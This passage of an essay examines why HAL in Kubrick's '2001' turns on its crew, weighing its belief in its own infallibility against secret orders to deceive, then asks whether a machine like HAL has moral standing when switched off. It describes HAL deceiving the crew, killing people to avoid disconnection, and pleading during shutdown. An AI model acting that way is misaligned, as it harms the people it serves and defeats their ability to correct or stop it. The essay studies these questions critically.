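If the machine starts with a zero probability that it is wrong, because no computer of its series has ever made a mistake, the numerator is 0 × 0.95, which is zero. The probability then stays at zero however many twins disagree, so the machine has to explain every contradiction by someone else's error.

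This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, and Good was one of the theorem's leading champions. According to Gizmodo, he did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, so that evidence could in principle change his mind. In his 1965 paper, he also discusses how to estimate the "probabilities of events that have never occurred". He calls this one of the main difficulties in statistical information retrieval, which he thought included human recall, and he considers such probabilities relevant to intelligence. A computer with a spotless record has the same difficulty in estimating how likely it is to be wrong, and Good would certainly not have put that probability at zero.

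A machine that puts its chance of error at zero does not need emotions to become dangerous. It will regard the astronauts' plan to disconnect it as a mistake that will wreck the mission. If it also ranks the mission above the crew, its certainty and that ranking are enough to lead it to kill them. Kubrick, however, told Gelmis that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis". Emotion could produce the same stubbornness, since people often reject evidence because it hurts their pride, but the stubbornness alone does not show that HAL has pride.

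### The order to keep a secret

Kubrick's diagnosis also does not explain why a computer with a perfect record made an error, only how HAL reacted to evidence of it.

The rival account traces HAL's breakdown to the orders it received. In Clarke's 1968 novel, HAL is designed to give information truthfully, but the authorities make it hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. The conflict slowly damages it, and it begins to make mistakes. The 1984 film sequel, *2010*, gives much the same explanation. As USC's *2001* recounts, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, blames contradictory orders from the White House. "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie," he says. He explains that HAL did not know how to lie, could not function and became paranoid.

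The secrecy account predates the sequel. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* notes that early drafts of the script also have the authorities ordering HAL to withhold the mission's purpose. It adds that in the finished film, HAL reports the false fault immediately after asking Bowman about the secrecy and mysteries around the voyage. The timing suggests a connection, but the questions may have been routine, since Bowman guesses that HAL is working on its psychology report on the crew and HAL agrees.

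Kubrick at one stage planned to have a second HAL explain why the first was acting as it did, according to Archives Hub's *Two HALs*. *Two HALs* prints part of a draft in which the second computer speaks to Bowman during the disconnection, calls itself HAL's friend and tells him that he is doing the right thing, because HAL has become "dangerously unreliable". Kubrick cut the second HAL, along with the film's narrator. The finished film mainly shows a machine that has made an error and will not admit it, which may be why he gave Gelmis that explanation and left out the secret orders.

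The two accounts are compatible. The order to deceive the crew could have caused HAL's first mistake, and HAL's certainty about itself could have turned that mistake into a disaster. The secrecy account explains more of the story, though the other is Kubrick's own explanation.

Kubrick may also have explained HAL in other interviews. Hunt and Ulivieri list others from these months, including one by Gelmis in *Newsday* on 4 June 1968, one by Renaud Walter in *Positif* that winter, and one by Maurice Rapf in the magazine *Action* in January 1969. The *Newsday* piece is the natural place to look for an earlier version of the answer in Gelmis's book. If the diagnosis of HAL appears there, Kubrick gave it within two months of refusing to give Kohler one.

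The secrecy account also explains HAL's breakdown without emotion. A computer required both to answer the crew truthfully and to conceal the mission's purpose will face questions it cannot answer without breaking one of those rules. The conflict disappears if nobody is left alive to ask. Garfinkel (1997) describes HAL's duties a little differently, as protecting its passengers and ensuring that the secret mission succeeds. Those goals are compatible until the passengers decide to switch off the computer that is running the mission. HAL then has to rank one goal above the other, and a bad ranking is enough to make it kill the crew. In the novel, Clarke compares HAL's discomfort at hiding the truth to human guilt, but when HAL decides to remove the crew, it does so "without rancor".

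The best evidence that HAL has emotions is the scene where Bowman pulls out its modules and HAL says it is afraid. Neither a fixed belief nor contradictory orders would explain why a machine would say that. Fear would, and most audiences surely take the scene that way. HAL could also be appealing to pity, since reassurance and promises have just failed to stop Bowman. Or it could be using the language of feeling because its makers wanted it to be easy to talk to, as Bowman told the television interviewer.

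## Machines beyond human understanding and their moral standing

Whether HAL can really feel fear matters most when Bowman switches it off. Kubrick considered what people might owe such a machine in remarks that appear in Walker's *Stanley Kubrick Directs* (1971). He imagined a computer that learns by experience and has more information than any group of human geniuses. People would stop understanding it, and might then find it hard to explain why its intelligence was any less "sacrosanct" than their own. Most readers know the passage from *Wired*'s 1997 reprint or from later copies, so its general sense is more reliable than its exact wording.

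Kubrick makes one claim about machines whose reasoning people can no longer follow, and another about moral standing, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. Either claim could be true without the other. Nobody can follow every detail of a storm, but this leads no one to think it has interests. Biologists understand much about how pain works in a mouse, but that understanding is no reason to ignore the mouse's pain.

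### Why a learning machine is hard to follow

A person writes every rule in an ordinary program, so if a payroll program pays someone twice, a programmer can trace the error to the faulty line. A machine that learns develops some of its rules itself. In a network of artificial neurons, the kind of machine I. J. Good expected, experience makes tiny adjustments to the strength of a huge number of connections. The connections have no labels, and a single one may play a part in thousands of unrelated answers, so an engineer can print out every number in the network and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Alan Turing anticipated this in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

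Kubrick's other reason is the amount of information the machine holds. Abrams quotes a draft of the novel in which the ship's computer has a memory "equivalent to a great library", containing most of the classics, thousands of technical and scientific works, and several hundred of the best films ever made, going back to Chaplin. The machine becomes opaque when it combines this information into a conclusion that no one person knows enough to check. A large memory alone would not make it opaque, because anyone can look things up in a library. Poole resigns his chess game on HAL's word, but he could have worked out the moves with a few minutes at the board, whereas people would often have no way to check the conclusions of a machine like the one Kubrick describes.

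Kubrick had made a more modest claim to Gelmis, that such a machine could become "as incomprehensible as a human being", a degree of opacity people already live with in one another. In their 1972 conversation, Gelmis asked him what makes a first-rate mind. Kubrick answered in computer terms, "information, data processing", and then said that no one was sure how the brain worked. He said it could not process information like a computer but found memories much faster than any computer could. A single smell might bring back something from twenty years ago, and he mentioned a theory that the brain stores each memory everywhere at once. He treated the brain as more mysterious than the computer, the reverse of the passage in Walker's book.

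Developers in 2025 and 2026 only partly understood their own models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another found the exact last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. They said that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Kubrick was right that machines would become hard to understand, but if anything he expected it too late, because networks far less capable than any genius were already hard to follow.

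### From intelligence to moral standing

In his remarks, Kubrick moves quickly from machines that people can't understand to how people should treat them. Filled out, his argument might go like this. People treat human life as inviolable and animal life as much less so, and they often cite human intelligence as the reason. If that is the reason, a machine more intelligent than a person has at least as good a claim to protection, and anyone who denies the claim has to point to some other difference between them. Kubrick suggests that this difference may be hard to find, but he doesn't say that machines have rights.

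A machine's material seems a poor basis for deciding whether it has moral standing. Kubrick expected people to become part machine, and it would be strange if they lost some of their moral standing with each organ they replaced.

The capacity to feel is a much better candidate for the basis of moral standing. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, argued in 1789 that our treatment of animals should depend on whether they can suffer, not on whether they can reason or talk. Babies reason less well than some adult animals, yet a baby's pain counts as much as anyone's. A chess program can beat every human player, but closing it harms nobody, because nothing that happens to the program is good or bad for it. On this view, Kubrick's machine could know more than all the geniuses in history and still have no moral standing if it could not feel.

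If greater intelligence gives a being a greater moral claim, people could also have a weaker claim than more intelligent beings. Kubrick told Gelmis that very old civilisations might be as far above man "as we are from the ants", and wondered how a sentient ant would see the foot that crushed its anthill. He was talking about aliens and the idea of God, not about ethics. But if intelligence is the test, people would have very little basis for objecting if such a civilisation harmed them. If the test is the capacity to feel, they could at least object that the harm makes them suffer.

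Kubrick believed that highly intelligent machines would inevitably have emotions, so he could answer the objection that moral standing requires feelings as well as intelligence. If he was right, any machine intelligent enough to raise the question of its moral standing would also have feelings.

This only works if the machine feels the emotions, and a machine could have something that functions like fear without feeling anything unpleasant. Kubrick could settle the matter for HAL by writing in a draft script that it was conscious and could feel pain, but nobody can do that for a real machine. People often dismiss machine feelings on the ground that a computer merely follows its program. Engineers who cannot say what a machine is doing are in a weak position to argue that, but they are in no better position to show that it does feel. Not understanding a machine is therefore a reason to be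 unsure about its moral standing, and Kubrick needs a separate argument to show that it has any.

### Disconnecting HAL

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (2020) discusses whether the deaths on the ship count as murder. David Stork, who introduces the essay, also considers HAL's own "death" and raises the problem of murder "by a machine and of a machine". These are separate questions, since a baby can be murdered but cannot commit murder. A machine might conceivably plan a killing, and so be to blame for it, without being able to suffer.

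By the time Bowman climbs into the computer's memory, HAL has killed four people and tried to kill him. He would be justified in using force against a human who had done that, so he may disconnect HAL even if its intelligence is as sacrosanct as his. HAL's moral standing would affect only how he does it. He ought to do no more damage than he needs to, stop once he is safe, and keep the modules in case someone can restore HAL later. In the sequel, Dr Chandra does restore HAL, which makes the disconnection look more like a long anaesthetic than an execution. Bowman cannot know this will happen, and he has good reason not to leave HAL only partly disconnected.

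The harder case comes earlier, when Bowman and Poole agree in the pod to shut down HAL's higher functions if the antenna part does not fail. HAL has not hurt anyone yet and, as far as they know, has made one mistake about one piece of equipment. They would have relieved a human officer of duty for the same mistake, but nobody would have suggested switching off his mind. The plan is ordinary maintenance if HAL has no moral standing, but if it does, they are planning to do something very serious to a crew member for being wrong, without telling it. They could still be right, since HAL controls everything they need to stay alive and they may have no way to suspend it from duty while leaving it awake. But they would need a justification like that, and neither of them looks for one in the film.

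The film pushes its audience towards HAL's side. Bowman removes HAL's modules slowly while HAL pleads, whereas the deaths of the three sleeping men are shown through a message on a screen, "Life Functions Terminated". Abrams quotes the critic Michel Chion, who noticed that "functions" can describe a computer as well as a living body. Abrams also cites the view that viewers feel more for HAL during the disconnection than for any other character. This is good evidence of Kubrick's skill, but it can't show that HAL deserves the sympathy, since a director can make people cry over a puppet.

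An argument Kubrick made about *A Clockwork Orange* in his 1972 conversation with Gelmis also fits HAL's disconnection. He complained that Hollywood films against lynching always had the mob hang an innocent man. Nobody had ever denied that this was wrong, so the films proved nothing. To show that lynching itself is wrong, he said, a film has to make the victim guilty. He was explaining why Alex, the thug whom the state conditions into harmlessness, had to be vicious, and he did not apply the point to HAL. Disconnecting an innocent computer would be easy to condemn, but many people find the scene hard to watch even though HAL is guilty.

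### Children, hybrids and neighbours

Kubrick was fond of machines. He told Kloman that man had a deep emotional relationship with his machines, "which are his children", and that machines were beginning to attract affection and even obsession. His examples were the smell of a Nikon camera and the feel of an Italian sports car or a beautiful tape recorder. He said it was "because the machines are so sexy" when Kloman mentioned a magazine story about how often marriages broke up near the space installations.

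Kloman had just asked whether man learned to love his tools as he learned to love the Bomb in *Dr. Strangelove*. Kubrick had been saying that all technology grew out of the first weapon, and that people had always had a "fantastic love of the weapon". So the machines he calls children include some very dangerous ones. In this answer, he describes them as things people love and doesn't suggest that they might love anyone in return.

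Elsewhere in the interview, Kubrick said that once science has overcome death, "you become part-animal, part-machine, then all machine". He thought people might achieve immortality within a couple of hundred years, and he spoke of the "advantages and perfection of the non-biological condition". In his interview with Gelmis, he said he wanted the HAL scenes to make people think about "what it would be like to share a planet with such creatures".

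These pictures suggest different obligations. Parents owe their children care, and a person who slowly became a machine would presumably keep his rights. Neighbours can be strangers, and people would have to work out from scratch what they owed them. Kubrick never tried to reconcile the three pictures. The remarks in Walker's book best fit the picture of machines as neighbours, because they concern a separate being whose thoughts people cannot follow.

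### Moravec's reading

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent robots would become humanity's heirs. In *Stanley Kubrick's A.I. film and my Mind Children book*, Moravec (2001) suggests that Kubrick liked the book because it expressed "ideas he had settled on decades before". He cites the Kloman interview, in which, by his account, Kubrick says that we should think of machines as our children and as a way to overcome our biological limits.

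Moravec recalls that Kubrick's assistant, Anthony Frewin, left him a phone message in 1993 saying how much Kubrick had appreciated *Mind Children* and asking about Moravec's next book. Moravec sent chapters of it as he finished them, the last in May 1994. Around then, Frewin told him that Kubrick had wanted to speak to him but was "so very, very busy", and Moravec heard nothing more. Moravec also cites reports that Kubrick gave *Mind Children* to at least two of the writers working on his robot film *A.I.*, along with *Pinocchio* and the Brian Aldiss story he was basing the film on. Steven Spielberg eventually made the film, and in its last part very advanced robots bring a human being back to life.

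The 1968 quotations only partly support Moravec. Kubrick did call machines our children, but he was describing how people feel about cameras and cars. He didn't say that people should think of machines that way or that the children would inherit anything. His line about becoming all machine is closer to Moravec's view, but it describes people turning into machines rather than being succeeded by them. Kubrick also introduced that idea with "It's generally thought", in reply to a question about life on other planets. When Kloman asked about human beings in particular, Kubrick said that man would "probably remain more or less in the state he is in now".

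The stronger evidence is in the Gelmis interview, which Moravec does not mention. In it, Kubrick says that machines with human intelligence or better will soon populate the Earth, but he speaks of sharing the planet with them, not of leaving it to them. He may have come to share Moravec's view by the 1990s, though he was preparing a film about robots and had good reason to read the book whether or not he agreed with it. In 1968 he believed that intelligence would probably not stay biological, but that does not mean he thought people should welcome their replacements.

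### What worried him more

Kubrick seems to have been much more afraid of nuclear war than of machines like HAL. He turned to it in the same answer in which he told Kloman that HAL had emotions. He said that people now had the means to destroy all life on Earth and still had their primitive instincts. Countries had "acted very responsibly since the nuclear bomb", he said, but careful planning and reasonable cooperation would not be enough to prevent an eventual catastrophe, because "the problem exists as long as the potential exists". He thought the problem was moral and spiritual, and perhaps evolutionary, and he called technical measures "first aid".

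A small danger that never goes away might worry him because the risk accumulates over time. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. The chance of avoiding one for a century is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of war. If better safeguards halved the yearly risk, the chance of war within the century would fall to about 39%. That reduction is well worth having, but the risk would still accumulate, only more slowly. To remove it, people would have to give up the weapons or change so that they would never use them.

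He had gone into more detail on the tape with Bernstein, though there he was discussing war planners and national leaders, not computers. Asked what hope there was, he said it was "basically just luck". He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's observers into key places, so that if a missile got away or an officer went mad, both sides would know at once that it was not an attack. But he doubted that anyone could imagine every accident in advance. He thought the people who wrote war scenarios were less inventive than a great novelist, or than reality, and that leaders who were sure they would never repeat 1914 might meet a "1985-type situation" they had not prepared for.

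Kubrick also thought the danger of nuclear war grew with time. Each year without a war made people feel safer, but he thought they were only getting used to the bomb. Hardly anyone could react emotionally to something so abstract, which they knew only from a few shots of mushroom clouds.

Kubrick did not blame the technology itself. Later on the tape, he points out a contrast in *2001* between the giant bombs in orbit, which he calls the negative use of nuclear energy, and the nuclear-powered spaceship, which is the good use.
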